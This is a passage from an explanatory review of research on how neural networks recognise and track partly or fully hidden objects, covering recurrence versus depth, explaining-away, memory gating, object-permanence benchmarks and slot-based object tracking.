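Kang and colleagues separated the effects of loops and extra layers by training 23 network designs on the same pictures. Each picture contained two items from a standard set of clothing images, each a T-shirt, pullover, bag or ankle boot. Both items were rotated and shifted, and the one in front covered 50 to 75% of the one behind. The network had to name both, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 possible answers.

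The feedforward designs ranged from a CNN with three convolutional layers to one with twelve, which also had four times as many units per layer. Most of the recurrent designs had three convolutional layers with loops and ran for two, five or ten steps. They usually classified the front item at the second-to-last step and the item behind it at the last.

Among networks with the same number of layers, the recurrent ones were more accurate, and they improved when they ran for longer. But the twelve-layer CNN outperformed most of the recurrent networks and came close to the best one, which ran for ten steps. Accuracy depended only weakly on the number of weights and much more on computational depth, the largest number of successive weighted-sum-and-nonlinearity steps between input and output. Kang and colleagues calculate the depth of an ordinary recurrent network by adding its layers and repeats,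 because at each step along the longest path a signal either moves up a layer or goes round a loop. Four layers and six repeats therefore give a depth of ten. Accuracy rose with depth up to about eight and then levelled off.

One of the twelve-layer CNNs shared weights across several of its layers, as an unrolled loop does, and it did slightly worse than the version with separate weights. Repeating an operation therefore did not help with these pictures beyond the depth it added. This fits the earlier results, since the recurrent networks of Tang and colleagues and Ernst and colleagues were also deeper than the networks they were compared with.

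### Explaining-away

Recurrent networks did benefit from recognising the item in front, in a way that resembles explaining-away. In probability theory, this means that finding one cause of an observation makes other causes less likely. Suppose that 5% of circles have a notch at a certain spot, and that a box independently covers that spot in 20% of pictures. The outline is then missing there in 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 24% of pictures. When the outline is missing, the probability of a notch is 0.05 / 0.24, or 21%. Once the network has recognised the box, the probability falls back to 5%, because the box would hide the outline with or without a notch.

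Kang and colleagues looked for this effect by training some networks to name both items and others to name only the one behind. Nearly all the recurrent networks that named the front item first were better at naming the one behind than networks trained on that item alone. Feedforward networks, which gave both answers at once, did slightly worse when they had to name both. Naming the item behind first did not help recurrent networks name the front item, which was fully visible anyway, so the benefit did not come merely from having a second task. Recurrent networks that named the front item first were also better at naming the one behind than networks of equal depth that answered in the reverse order.

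In a further test, a network processed a picture for one step and named the front item. The researchers then replaced its state with that of an identical network that had processed a different picture, with the same item behind but a front item that differed in category, orientation or both. If the network used information about the occluder from its state at the next step, the swap should reduce its accuracy on the item behind. It did, most of all when the swap affected the lower layers. A corresponding swap had little effect on naming the front item. This is stronger evidence than a difference in accuracy between networks, because it shows that the network used the information its loops carried.

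CORnet-R, a recurrent model of the primate visual system, also showed the effect on realistic pictures of furnished rooms. It named the covered object more accurately when it had to name the occluder first, but the difference shrank the longer the model ran.

A feedforward network can also identify the occluder before the hidden item. Kang and colleagues built CNNs that classified the front item at an intermediate layer and the hidden item at a later one. They compared these with CNNs that classified the hidden item first, at the same depth as in the original networks. In all three pairs, classifying the occluder first gave better accuracy on the hidden item. Explaining-away therefore depends on having information about the occluder in time to use it, which is possible with or without a loop.

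### Whether people explain occluders away

Kang and colleagues also tested people, who can't be prevented from noticing the object in front. Participants first saw a single object, then a picture of one object partly covering another, and had to name the covered one. They were right 76.5% of the time when the first object was the one that covered the other in the picture, and 72.5% when it was a random object. They also answered about 40 milliseconds faster when they had already seen the covering object. The difference in accuracy held for light, medium and heavy occlusion.

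The experiment ran online, and only 41 of 182 participants passed the quality checks. It also had no condition without a preview, so some of the difference may come from the random object distracting participants rather than the occluder helping them. The result is consistent with explaining-away but doesn't show whether the brain uses loops for it.

An illusory occluder doesn't seem to give such help. In *The neural processes of illusory occlusion in object recognition*, Ramírez-Haro, Moerel and colleagues (2026) showed objects with a piece missing, placed so that a Kanizsa triangle or square appeared to cover the gap. In the control pictures, they rotated the notched discs that create the illusion so that the shape disappeared. Across two behavioural experiments and one EEG experiment, they found no evidence that the illusory shape affected recognition of the object. The EEG recordings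 also carried information about the partial objects earlier than about the illusory shapes. The occluder may have emerged too late to be useful, which would fit the importance of order in the networks, but the experiment didn't test this.

### From naming to reconstructing

A network can get better at naming a partly covered boot without representing the hidden part. Kang and colleagues therefore built another recurrent network, Recon-Net, that outputs a picture of the whole item. It receives a picture of the partly covered item and a separate picture of the occluder. One part of the network estimates a compact description of the item, and a generator trained on whole items turns that description into an image. The network then uses the image to improve its estimate, over five steps in total.

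A classifier trained without occluded pictures could classify Recon-Net's reconstructions almost as well as a classifier trained on occluded pictures could classify the originals. Most of the improvement came in the first few steps, though Recon-Net sometimes started by reconstructing the wrong kind of item and corrected this later. It did much worse when the hidden item could be shifted and rotated, while the networks that only classified items handled these changes well. Kang and colleagues take this as a sign that reconstruction is harder than classification.

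Recon-Net comes closer to amodal completion than the other networks in the study, and it keeps its picture of the occluder separate from the item it infers. The study compared pictures with and without reconstruction. It did not compare Recon-Net with an equally deep feedforward version, so the results show that a loop can produce this behavior but not whether a loop is necessary.

### How well current networks name covered objects

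Feedforward networks have come close to people at naming covered objects, at least when the occluder is solid. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*, compared people and networks on real objects from 23 categories, cut out of video frames. The networks had learned from ImageNet and then from uncovered objects of these categories. Accuracy was as follows:

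| | Uncovered | Up to half covered | More than half covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a CNN | 76.1% | 69.6% | 58.7% |
| ResNeXt-50, a newer CNN | 79.9% | 69.0% | 62.0% |
| Swin, a network with attention | 94.0% | 83.7% | 77.2% |
| People | 94.7% | 86.2% | 80.0% |

The Swin network, trained on blended images, has no loops, but it uses attention, so it isn't a classic feedforward network. On the most heavily covered objects, it was only 2.8 percentage points behind people, or about five of the 184 pictures. ResNet-50 was 21.3 points behind, but it was already 18.6 points behind on uncovered objects, so most of its disadvantage has nothing to do with occlusion.

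Fine, scattered occluders are harder for these networks. When Kassaw and colleagues covered objects with grids or slanted lines, Swin fell well behind people, while solid boxes covering the same area left almost no gap. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for networks trained to match images with text. All four networks in its comparison by size held up less well against simulated snow and rain than against bars, grids or a single advancing black area. Like Swin, these four networks first divide an image into small patches. Kassaw and colleagues suggest that scattered occluders contaminate nearly every patch, while a solid one leaves many patches clean.

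The occluder's texture can also lower a network's accuracy. In *OASIC*, Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026) tested a network built on DINOv2, a large image model with attention, on identifying 196 types of car. Leaves and rubble reduced accuracy more than plain grey patches that hid just as much of the car. Their system first finds the regions that look unlike a car and paints them grey. It then estimates how much of the picture is covered and passes the picture to a classifier trained for that amount of occlusion. This scored 18.5 points higher than ordinary training on covered cars, with accuracy averaged over increasing levels of occlusion. Like the CNNs that named the occluder first, the system finds the occluder before it classifies the object behind it, with no loop between the two stages. Painting the occluder grey keeps it from misleading the classifier, but the system doesn't restore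 the hidden part of the car.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, compared loops with extra layers more directly. They tested 15 CNNs, with and without loops, on eight object categories under 17 conditions, most of which covered or removed part of the object. For two families of recurrent networks, they built feedforward controls with extra layers and a similar number of weights. Larger networks were more accurate, and once the researchers accounted for size, loops made no significant difference. The networks' mistakes didn't favour loops either. Larger recurrent networks confused categories in less human-like ways than smaller ones did, while feedforward networks showed no such trend.

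VGG-16, the most accurate of the 15, is the same design that represented a covered square as more like a notched square than a full one. It can evidently name covered objects well without completing them.

### What loops add for a still picture

The clearest benefit of recurrence is that a network needs fewer weights. Kang and colleagues found recurrent networks far more accurate than feedforward ones with the same number of weights, and their twelve-layer CNN matched the recurrent networks only by being much larger. This supports van Bergen and Kriegeskorte's argument about realistic network size. The results of Maniquet and colleagues seem to conflict with this finding, but they compared only 15 networks, which differed in several ways and had not been trained on covered objects. The reduction in weights is well supported for small networks trained on the task but uncertain for larger ones.

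There is less evidence that adjustable depth helps with occlusion. The network that stopped once its confidence was high enough was tested on ordinary image recognition, and Kang and colleagues' networks ran for a fixed number of steps. People take longer to complete shapes when more of the outline is covered. A system that runs until it reaches an answer might do the same, but none of these experiments tested whether a recurrent network does.

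None of these studies found an inference about still pictures that only a loop can perform. Deep CNNs nearly matched the best recurrent network at naming covered objects, and they benefited from recognising the occluder first. Most of the studies measured naming, so they provide little evidence about which networks represent the hidden part. So far, the evidence supports Peters and Kriegeskorte's objection about the size of feedforward networks, but not the stronger claim that such networks can't complete objects. Once the ball is completely out of sight, a loop must instead carry information that the current picture no longer contains.

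## Gating: keeping the memory of a hidden object while the eye sees something else

A stored state can carry the ball's position from one frame to the next, but the network keeps receiving input while the ball is hidden. That input now describes the box. Suppose one unit stores the brightness at the ball's place and gives equal weight to its old value and the new input:

m_t = ½ m_(t−1) + ½ x_t

If the input is 1 for the ball and 0 for the box, the memory falls to 0.5 after one hidden frame, 0.125 after three and 0.001 after ten. The simple memory unit for the two screens avoided this decay because only a half-covered ball could add to it, but for the same reason nothing could ever clear it. A more useful memory would update from the input while the ball is in view and stay unchanged while the box hides it, which a fixed weight on x_t can't achieve.

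### Three kinds of gate

Peters and Kriegeskorte describe three ways for one signal to control whether another gets through. A multiplicative gate scales the signal by a number between 0 and 1. The network calculates this number from its current input x and its state h, usually as

i = σ(Wx + Uh + b), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The gate is 99.3% open when the sum in brackets is 5 and 0.7% open when it is −5. Training can produce weights that make the sum strongly negative whenever something box-like covers the ball's last position.

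Subtractive gating removes the part of the input that the network has already predicted. If the network predicts a brightness of 0.3 because the box is there, and the input is 0.3, nothing remains to disturb the memory. When the ball comes out and the input jumps to 1, a difference of 0.7 gets through. This is a form of explaining-away, and it lets unpredicted input in automatically. But errors in the prediction also get through, and if the memory sums its inputs, a constant error of 0.02 per frame adds up to 0.2 over ten frames.

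With tagging, every signal keeps its full strength but carries a label for the object it belongs to. In the brain, the label might be timing, so that neurons responding to the ball fire together and those responding to the box fire at another moment. Whether the brain groups features this way is much disputed. Artificial networks can imitate it with complex numbers, whose size r gives the strength of a feature and whose angle, the phase, identifies the object. A receiving unit could then count only the part of each signal that matches its own phase:

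contribution = r · cos θ

where θ is the difference between the two phases. A signal with the same phase counts in full, and one that is 90 degrees away counts for nothing.

### A memory cell over ten hidden frames

The best-known gated memory is the long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. In its now standard form, it uses multiplicative gates, and each cell holds a value c:

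c_t = f_t · c_(t−1) + i_t · g_t

Here g_t is the new content that the current input and previous state suggest. The input gate i_t controls how much of it enters, and the forget gate f_t controls how much of the old value stays. With the input gate closed, i_t is 0 and each hidden frame simply multiplies the stored value by f_t. After ten frames, a forget gate of 0.9 has kept 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while one of 0.99 has kept 90%. Small differences matter more the longer the ball is hidden:

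| Forget gate | 10 frames | 30 frames | 100 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 4% | under 0.01% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 74% | 37% |

At 30 frames per second, the middle column is a single second behind the box.

The input gate also has to close almost completely. Suppose the stored value is 1, the forget gate is 0.99, and the box produces a new value of −1 in every frame. With the input gate 1% open, the cell holds 0.81 after ten frames. With the gate 10% open, it holds −0.05, so the memory is lost. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, links the two gates by setting f = 1 − i, so it can't let in more of the new value without dropping more of the old one.

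### Moving the memory along

Even a perfect memory cell only holds a value. If the ball disappears at pixel 20 while moving three pixels per frame, it is at pixel 50 ten frames later, but a cell that lost nothing would still give 20. The network has to store the speed as well and use it to update the position:

p_t = p_(t−1) + v_(t−1), with v_t = v_(t−1)

This is the prediction step of the Bayes filter without the uncertainty. If the stored speed fades by 10% per frame, the estimate advances 19.5 pixels instead of 30.

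People seem to make a rough calculation of this kind. Peters and Kriegeskorte review experiments in which people who saw a rotating object suddenly vanish remembered it as turned slightly further than it was. People also appear to use a hidden object's speed but not its acceleration. A rough estimate may be enough, since the visual system only has to match the ball that reappears with the one expected nearby.

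*Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023) describes Loci-Looped, a network trained on 1,000 computer-generated videos of up to seven objects, some of which passed behind others. The network has a separate memory for each object, and a "percept gate" controls how much each memory is updated from the current image and how much from the network's own prediction. The network learned to close this gate during occlusion, when on average 99.2% of the update came from its prediction, and to keep updating the hidden object's position. Of the models compared, only Loci-Looped kept a stable representation throughout the occlusion and followed the hidden path precisely. But the other models differed in more than their gates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's contribution. All objects in the training videos also moved in a straight line at constant speed, which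 is the easiest motion to extrapolate.

### A memory without gates

A plain recurrent network can learn to protect a memory too. In *Rethinking Infant Knowledge*, Munakata, McClelland and colleagues (1997) trained one with 15 internal units to predict the next step of a simple display. A barrier moved in front of a stationary ball, covered it for three to seven steps and moved away. While the ball was covered, the input was the same as when there was no ball.

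The measure of the network's memory was how strongly it predicted the ball's return when there was a ball, minus how strongly it predicted one when there was none. This difference started near zero and grew over 1,000 rounds of training, and at every point it was smaller after longer delays. The internal activity for the hidden ball also became more like that for the visible ball, but faded with each hidden step. All 20 runs with different starting weights showed this general pattern. In another version with 35 objects, the network remembered five that were absent from training almost as well as the rest, probably because they shared features with familiar ones.

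Recurrence and training were therefore enough without special gates, but the task was much easier than natural vision. The ball never moved, and the ball and the barrier had separate input units, so the barrier could not look like a change in the ball. Ondrúška and Posner's recurrent network, which also had no LSTM-style gates, tracked moving discs as they passed behind others. During training it learned to complete partly visible objects before it learned to track fully hidden ones, which fits the view that permanence requires something beyond completion. It learned almost equally well whether or not training supplied the true positions of hidden objects.

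Munakata and colleagues proposed that infants' memories of hidden objects also strengthen gradually, and that the sight of an occluder interferes with a weak memory. This would explain why five-month-olds reach for an object in the dark, where no visual input conflicts with the memory, but not for one under a cover.

They also tested whether infants fail to retrieve hidden toys only because the action is too complicated. In the last of three experiments, 12 seven-month-olds learned to push a button that brought a toy within reach. With a transparent screen in front, the infants pushed it on an average of 4.7 of seven trials when there was a toy and 2.9 when there was none. With an opaque screen, the averages were 3.6 and 3.5. The action was the same in both cases, so its difficulty can't explain why the toy made no difference behind the opaque screen. The result is consistent with a weak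 memory of the hidden toy, but it doesn't show that interference from the screen weakened that memory, which could also have faded by itself.

### When the occluder carries the object away

So far the box has only interfered with the memory of the ball. But if someone puts a cup over the ball and slides the cup across the table, the cup's movement is the best evidence of where the ball is. A network that shut out all input from the cup would lose track of the ball. The network has to ignore the cup's appearance but use its position.

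In *Learning Object Permanence from Video*, Shamsian, Kleinfeld and colleagues (2020) built a system called OPNet for both situations. They generated about 14,000 ten-second videos, each with 300 frames, in which a small golden ball moves among other solid objects. In the test set, the ball is visible in 64% of frames, fully hidden behind something in 3%, inside a stationary container in 29%, and carried by a moving container in 4%.

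In OPNet, a CNN detects the visible objects and puts a box around each one. An LSTM then learns to weight these boxes according to which object the system should follow, such as the cup that now covers the ball. A second LSTM uses the result to estimate the ball's position. In the main experiments, training supplied the ball's correct position in every frame, including frames where it was hidden.

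Two hand-written programs show why a single rule isn't enough. Both use the same detector and switch to another object when the ball vanishes. The first hands over to a standard visual tracker at the ball's last known location, while the second follows whichever detected object is closest to that location. The table gives the average overlap (IoU) with the correct box:

| | Visible | Behind something | In a container | Carried |
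|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual tracker | 90.3% | 53.6% | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| Nearest object | 90.1% | 47.0% | 55.4% | 55.9% |

Following the nearest object works better when the ball is inside that object but worse when the ball is behind it. An average over all frames would hide much of this difference, because the ball is visible in nearly two thirds of them.

Shamsian and colleagues report that OPNet outperformed these programs and several learned alternatives. Three of those alternatives also passed the same detected boxes to an LSTM, one of them after an attention stage. Gates, recurrence and the detections therefore can't explain OPNet's advantage over these three, which most likely comes from its separate step for deciding which object to follow.

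PermaTrack, a 2021 system for tracking cars and pedestrians, adds a gated recurrent memory to a tracker that otherwise compares pairs of frames. People can't easily label the position of a car they can't see, so PermaTrack's developers also trained it on computer-generated street scenes, for which the hidden positions are known. A gate can't replace this training, because training adjusts the weights to remember a hidden car only if the loss function penalizes losing track of it.

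### Identical objects: PathTracker

No two objects in an OPNet video look the same, so a system could lose track of the ball while it is hidden and recognise it when it reappears. *Tracking Without Re-recognition in Humans and Machines* (Linsley, Malik and colleagues, 2021) introduced the PathTracker test, which rules this out by making all the objects identical. One dot starts inside a red marker and moves among the others along a smooth, random path. The viewer has to say whether this dot or a different one ends up in a blue marker, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Dots sometimes briefly occupy the same place as they cross, and a single frame then can't show which is which.

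The videos had 32, 64 or 128 frames, and people watched them at ten frames per second. Every network trained on 20,000 videos with 14 distractors, and the main tests used 1, 14 or 25 distractors. People did better than chance in every condition, but their scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers excluded 74 of the 180 participants in the main experiment for poor results on the practice videos.

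Several of the networks were CNNs with filters that extend over time, and others were versions of TimeSformer, a video network built on attention. None of these has a loop, but they received the whole video at once, so their input contained the information they needed. With 32 frames and 14 distractors, nearly all the CNNs and a TimeSformer pretrained on photographs were within the range of human accuracy. None were with 25 distractors. Their accuracy also dropped with a single distractor, which should make the task easier, so they had probably learned something specific to the number of dots in training. With 64 frames, their accuracy fell steeply, even though they had trained on videos of that length.

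Adding gates and a loop did not solve the problem by itself. A convolutional GRU was no better than chance even with 32 frames. The only network to match people in every condition was the researchers' own gated recurrent circuit, InT (short for "Index-and-Track"). It has units that excite and units that inhibit, each with a gated memory. It also has an attention signal, which compares the new frame with the memory of earlier ones and adjusts the inhibition at each location:

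a_t = σ(W_z ∗ z_t + W_a ∗ e_(t−1))

Here z_t is the processed frame, e_(t−1) is the excitatory memory, and ∗ applies a filter at every position. Because the memory lags behind the frame, the difference between them reflects motion. The attention signal followed the target until it crossed another dot, then split and followed both.

The convolutional GRU had the same input stage, output stage and training videos as InT, so the difference must lie in how the circuit arranges its gates and connections. When Linsley and colleagues removed or changed parts of InT, some versions did slightly better than the original with 64 frames and 14 distractors, but their accuracy dropped sharply with more distractors or 128 frames. A version that discouraged attention to several places at once did worse than the CNNs. However, the researchers designed InT for this kind of task, and the GRU may have failed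 only because training did not find good weights for it. PathTracker also hides the target only briefly at each crossing, so it tests whether a network can avoid confusing similar objects more than how long it can remember one behind a box.

InT's effect on tracking in natural video depended on how it was trained. Linsley and colleagues added the circuit to TransT, an attention-based tracker that searches each frame for something that looks like the target. They then covered parts of the test videos with blocks of scrambled pixels. TransT alone had an average overlap of 55.2% with the correct box. The overlap rose to 56.9% with InT trained on sequences of eight frames, but fell to 25.4% with InT trained on single frames. Both versions had the same gates and loops, so the difference came from training on sequences. On unaltered videos from the same collection, TransT did equally well with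 and without the version of InT trained on sequences.

### Objects that change: FeatureTracker

A hidden object may also look different when it comes out, as in the tunnel effect. *Tracking Objects That Change in Appearance with Phase Synchrony* (Muzellec, Linsley and colleagues, 2024) extended PathTracker to objects whose appearance changes. In its FeatureTracker task, a target and ten distractors move for 32 frames while their colours and shapes gradually change. The networks trained on 100,000 videos that used half the range of colours and one rule for changing the shapes. The tests then introduced colours from the other half, a different rule for changing the shapes, or both.

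Fifty people each practised on 20 videos. They were then right on 82% of videos of the practised kind, 84% with new colours, 81% with new shapes and 86% with both. In a second comparison, they were right 92% of the time when colour and shape both changed and 79% when neither did. Changing colour and shape apparently helped, perhaps because the objects looked less alike.

Most of the networks, including InT, matched or exceeded people on videos like those in training but fell close to chance with new colours. The exception was a version of InT that tags objects by phase, using complex numbers in its attention signal. It learned to give the target one phase and the distractors another, and to keep those phases from frame to frame. With new colours, it did significantly better than the other networks, though still worse than people. In the second comparison, only this network's accuracy stayed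 within the human range in all conditions.

Size doesn't explain the phase network's advantage, since it has 171,580 weights and enlarging the ordinary InT to 177,010 did not improve the InT's results. The difference in training is a more serious concern. The other networks learned only from whether the target reached the blue marker, whereas the phase network also learned from masks that showed which pixels in every frame belonged to the target, the distractors and the background. Muzellec and colleagues acknowledge that it did not learn to use phase properly without the masks. The network did worse when they scrambled the phases at every step, so the lasting tag seems to matter. To separate the effect of the tag from that of the masks, they would need to train an ordinary InT to predict the same masks.

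Another test bears directly on object permanence because the distractors could cover the target completely as they crossed its path, whereas the target was always visible in the training videos. The phase network remained more accurate than the others. In one example, the activity for the distractor dropped while the distractor covered the target, which resembles gating of the occluder.

Muzellec and colleagues also tested some networks trained in newer ways. VideoMAE, which learns from video by reconstructing blanked-out parts, did about as well as the other networks with attention, which had struggled even with familiar colours and shapes. SAM 2, a large model for following objects through video, was marked correct on almost none of the videos. That score is misleading, because a video counted as correct only if the predicted mask overlapped the target by more than 90%, and FeatureTracker's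 objects fit in a five-by-five-pixel square. If an object has nine pixels and the mask misses one, the overlap is 8/9, or 89%, and the model fails even though it found the right object.

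## Separate records for separate objects: object files, slots and binding without slots

Gates can keep the box out of the ball's memory, but they don't keep the memories of two hidden objects apart. Suppose a red square and a blue circle have both gone behind the box, and a network remembers them with four units that stand for red, blue, square and circle. If it simply adds up the features, it gets

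red square + blue circle = (1, 0, 1, 0) + (0, 1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

red circle + blue square = (1, 0, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 1, 0) = (1, 1, 1, 1)

The totals are the same, so no later layer can recover which colour belonged to which shape. This is called the superposition catastrophe. It is one form of the binding problem, the question of how a network links features that belong together.

While both objects are in view, a CNN can use position to tell which color belongs to which shape, because its early layers register red and square at one place and blue and circle at another. Peters and Kriegeskorte point out that units in higher layers receive input from several objects at once, so position helps less there. Once both objects are behind the same box, they may be in the same position.

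A separate unit for every combination would remove the ambiguity, but ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes would need 1,000 units instead of 30. The network would also be limited to combinations it had already learned, whereas people can perceive a three-legged camel with wings the first time they see one.

### Separate units or separate directions

One remedy is to give each object its own set of units, called a slot. The first pair of objects then becomes (1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1) and the second becomes (1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 0), so the two pairs are easy to tell apart.

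The other remedy keeps all objects in one shared population of units but writes each in a different direction. Let x be the features of one object and y those of the other, and let eight units hold

(x + y, x − y)

Every unit now depends on both objects. The first four units hold (1, 1, 1, 1) for either pair, as before. The last four hold (1, −1, 1, −1) for the red square and blue circle, and (1, −1, −1, 1) for the red circle and blue square. Adding the two halves and dividing by two gives x, and subtracting the second half from the first and dividing by two gives y. The phase tags in the FeatureTracker network are a related idea.

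Both remedies need a way to assign each object its own record. If one slot holds both the square and the circle, the original problem returns inside that slot.

### Slot attention

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (2020) introduced a method by which networks can learn this assignment, and most later slot networks build on it. A CNN first turns the image into a grid of patches, each with a list of features. The slots start out with random contents, and the network then repeats three steps a few times. It begins by calculating how well each patch n matches each slot k, a score m_nk, and converts the scores into shares with a softmax:

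a_nk = exp(m_nk) / Σ_j exp(m_nj)

The sum runs over the slots, so the shares of each patch add up to one. A slot can gain a larger share of a patch only if other slots lose some of theirs, and in this sense the slots compete. Each slot then gathers a weighted average of the patch features v_n:

u_k = Σ_n a_nk · v_n / Σ_n a_nk

Finally, a gated recurrent unit combines this average with the slot's old contents.

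For example, two slots, A and B, might divide an image with two red patches and one blue one. If each red patch scores 2 with A and 0 with B, and the blue patch scores 0 with A and 2 with B, the softmax gives A 88% of each red patch and 12% of the blue one. A's weighted average is then 94% red, and B's is 79% blue. In the next round, A matches the red patches even better, and the division becomes sharper.

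Training needs no labels. A decoder turns each slot into a small picture and a mask, the network combines these into a reconstruction, and the loss measures how far it is from the original image. All slots share the same weights, so any slot can hold any object, which is why the paper likens slots to object files. Networks trained on scenes with up to six objects still separated the objects well in scenes with up to ten when given more slots. On a dataset of Tetris-like blocks, however, one training run in five cut the images into stripes instead of separating the objects, and the researchers excluded that run from their average.

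### Slots in video

To follow objects through a video, a network has to keep each one in the same slot from frame to frame. Kipf, Elsayed and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Object-Centric Learning from Video*, did this with a network called SAVi, which alternates between predicting and correcting, like the Bayes filter. A predictor takes the slots from the last frame, lets them influence one another and estimates their next contents. Slot attention then starts from these estimates instead of random numbers and corrects them with the new frame. The slot that held the ball is therefore likely to be assigned the ball's patches again.

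The usual score for such networks, FG-ARI, measures how well the grouping of pixels by slot matches the true objects. It is near 0 for a random grouping and 100% for a perfect one. When computed over a whole video, it also falls if objects switch slots. On simple computer-generated videos, SAVi scored 92.8%, while the original slot attention, applied to each frame separately, scored 7.3%.

More realistic scenes were much harder. Without extra help, SAVi's slots settled on fixed regions of the image, often a patch or a stripe. SAVi reached 78.3% after Kipf and colleagues trained it to predict motion and gave it the centre of each object in the first frame. Even then, it could lose objects or swap their identities under heavy occlusion.

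*Temporally Consistent Object-Centric Learning by Contrasting Slots* (Manasyan, Seitzer and colleagues, 2024) adds a loss that rewards each slot for resembling itself in the previous frame and differing from every other slot in the training batch. The resulting network, SlotContrast, scored 38.0% on YouTube videos, against 31.2% for the best earlier method tested. That method tended to reassign slots when an object was almost completely covered, while SlotContrast kept the same assignments in the examples shown. But the loss applies only during training, so nothing stops a slot in the trained network from representing something else once its object has disappeared.

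### When a slot's object disappears

The weighted average causes the problem. Suppose the ball is behind the box, and its slot gets only 1% of each of ten box patches. These shares add up to 0.1, but the formula divides by that total, so the slot receives the average features of the box at full strength. The division removes the information about how little the slot received.

In one example from *TSA* (Nguyen, Tran and colleagues, 2026), a capsized kayak hides the kayaker, and the kayaker's slot gradually becomes a slot for the hull. When the kayaker reappears, a different slot represents them. Freezing the slot isn't enough to prevent this during training, because the decoder still uses every slot to help reconstruct each frame. Training can then reduce the loss by using the hidden kayaker's slot to help draw the water.

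Nguyen and colleagues give each slot a learned activation score between 0 and 1. A low score freezes the slot's contents and stops the slot from competing in the decoder. They report large gains on long videos with heavy occlusion. But a frozen slot keeps the object's old position, which is wrong if the object moves while hidden.

### Loci-Looped: predicting the hidden path

Loci-Looped, the network whose percept gate closes during occlusion, stores an object's appearance and position in separate codes and predicts both. *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* tested it on 35 videos in which one or two objects pass behind a large screen for about ten frames. A slot succeeded if its position error was under 10% when its object left the scene. Of Loci-Looped's slots, 96.6% succeeded, compared with 3.2% of SAVi's.

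SAVi differs from Loci-Looped in many ways, but two altered versions of Loci-Looped show how much the gate matters. Only 7.4% of slots succeeded without the loop that carries predictions forward internally, and 43.6% succeeded when a fixed rule set the gate according to how much of the object was visible. With the learned gate, even visible objects got 91.1% of each update from the network's own prediction. Training penalises the network for opening the gate, so it learns to predict without input even when input is available.

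The researchers also based a test on the infant experiments. In 11 videos, one of two objects failed to come out from behind the screen. The network's prediction error was higher than in normal videos when the object should have reappeared (p = 0.047), and the difference was clearer when the screen fell over and revealed nothing (p < 0.001). No object had vanished in the training videos, and until the screen fell, the network tended to represent the missing object as staying behind it.

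In another test, the researchers trained Loci-Looped and SAVi on videos with random frames blacked out. Loci-Looped still separated the objects in the black frames, with a grouping score of 0.86 out of 1, while SAVi's score fell to zero. Both tests used simple computer-generated scenes, and Loci-Looped needs a picture of the empty background.

### iSEE: learning from reappearance

*iSEE* (Paudel, Chhatkuli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs neither labels nor a background picture. It builds on SlotContrast, changing how the model handles objects that disappear.

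iSEE looks at a slot's attention before the division by its total. If the attention near the object's last position falls below half of its highest earlier value, the system holds the slot. It releases the slot when its strongest attention anywhere in the frame rises above 90% of the earlier maximum, so a partial glimpse of the object doesn't end the hold. Comparing each slot with its own past matters because some objects attract much more attention than others.

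Each slot also has two parts, 60 numbers for appearance and four for position. During a hold, the appearance stays fixed while a small additional network, the walker, updates the position. The walker begins at the patch where the object was last clearly visible and estimates where the content of that patch moves in the next frame:

π_t = π_(t−1) · T_t

Here π_t gives a probability for each patch, and T_t contains the probabilities of moving from one patch to another, which depend on how similar the patches look. This has the same form as the prediction step of the Bayes filter. If a cone covers the ball and slides away, the walker can follow the cone.

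The walker learns from the ball's reappearance. When the ball comes out, the held appearance usually leads the ball's old slot back to it, and the slot's new position becomes the target. Training then raises the probability that the walk ends there. The walker gets no information about where the ball was in between, so it has to learn the intermediate steps from the target alone.

The main test uses LA-CATER, the videos that Shamsian and colleagues made for OPNet. The target barely moves in most of the occlusions, so a system could succeed by remembering its last position. Paudel and colleagues therefore scored all 145 occlusions in which the target clearly moved and only 50 of the other 550. The table gives the percentage of hidden frames in which the predicted box overlapped the true one, averaged over IoU thresholds from 10% to 30%. RAM is a tracker trained with boxes, identities and visibility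 labels.

| | Behind something | In a container | Carried | Carried, moving camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 8.6 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Loci-Looped | 56.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 37.9 |
| iSEE's slot, left at its last visible position | 57.8 | 56.8 | 41.9 | 13.6 |
| iSEE | 80.5 | 84.2 | 78.7 | 46.3 |
| RAM | 73.8 | 86.7 | 81.0 | 81.1 |

With a still camera, iSEE comes close to RAM, the tracker that had labels, although RAM's published results include a correction step that Paudel and colleagues left out. The thresholds are lenient because iSEE's boxes come from a coarse grid, so the scores show that it locates the object roughly. Loci-Looped does no better with a still camera than a slot that stays in place. It had followed objects well when they moved in straight lines at constant speed, but a ball inside a moving cone does not move that way.

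Adding iSEE's components one at a time shows that remembering which object is hidden and knowing where it is are largely separate achievements:

| | Object returns to its old slot | Located while hidden |
|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | 32.2% | 6.6% |
| With slots held during occlusion | 77.6% | 19.6% |
| With appearance and position separated | 71.0% | 6.9% |
| With image features that contain no position | 82.0% | 30.1% |
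| With the walker | 86.3% | 80.9% |

Most of the improvement in identity comes from holding the slot, and most of the improvement in location comes from the walker. Separating appearance from position made results worse at first, because the image features still contained position and so the "appearance" half contained it too.

iSEE still has clear weaknesses. With a moving camera, it is worse at finding the objects in the first place, and its scores drop accordingly. On real driving videos, a car returned to its old slot after 48.4% of occlusions, compared with 29.0% for SlotContrast and 87.1% for RAM. There were only 39 occlusions to work with, too few to train the walker, so the researchers had to create artificial ones. A slot can also latch onto a similar-looking object, and the number of slots is fixed for each dataset.

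### Slots and human limits

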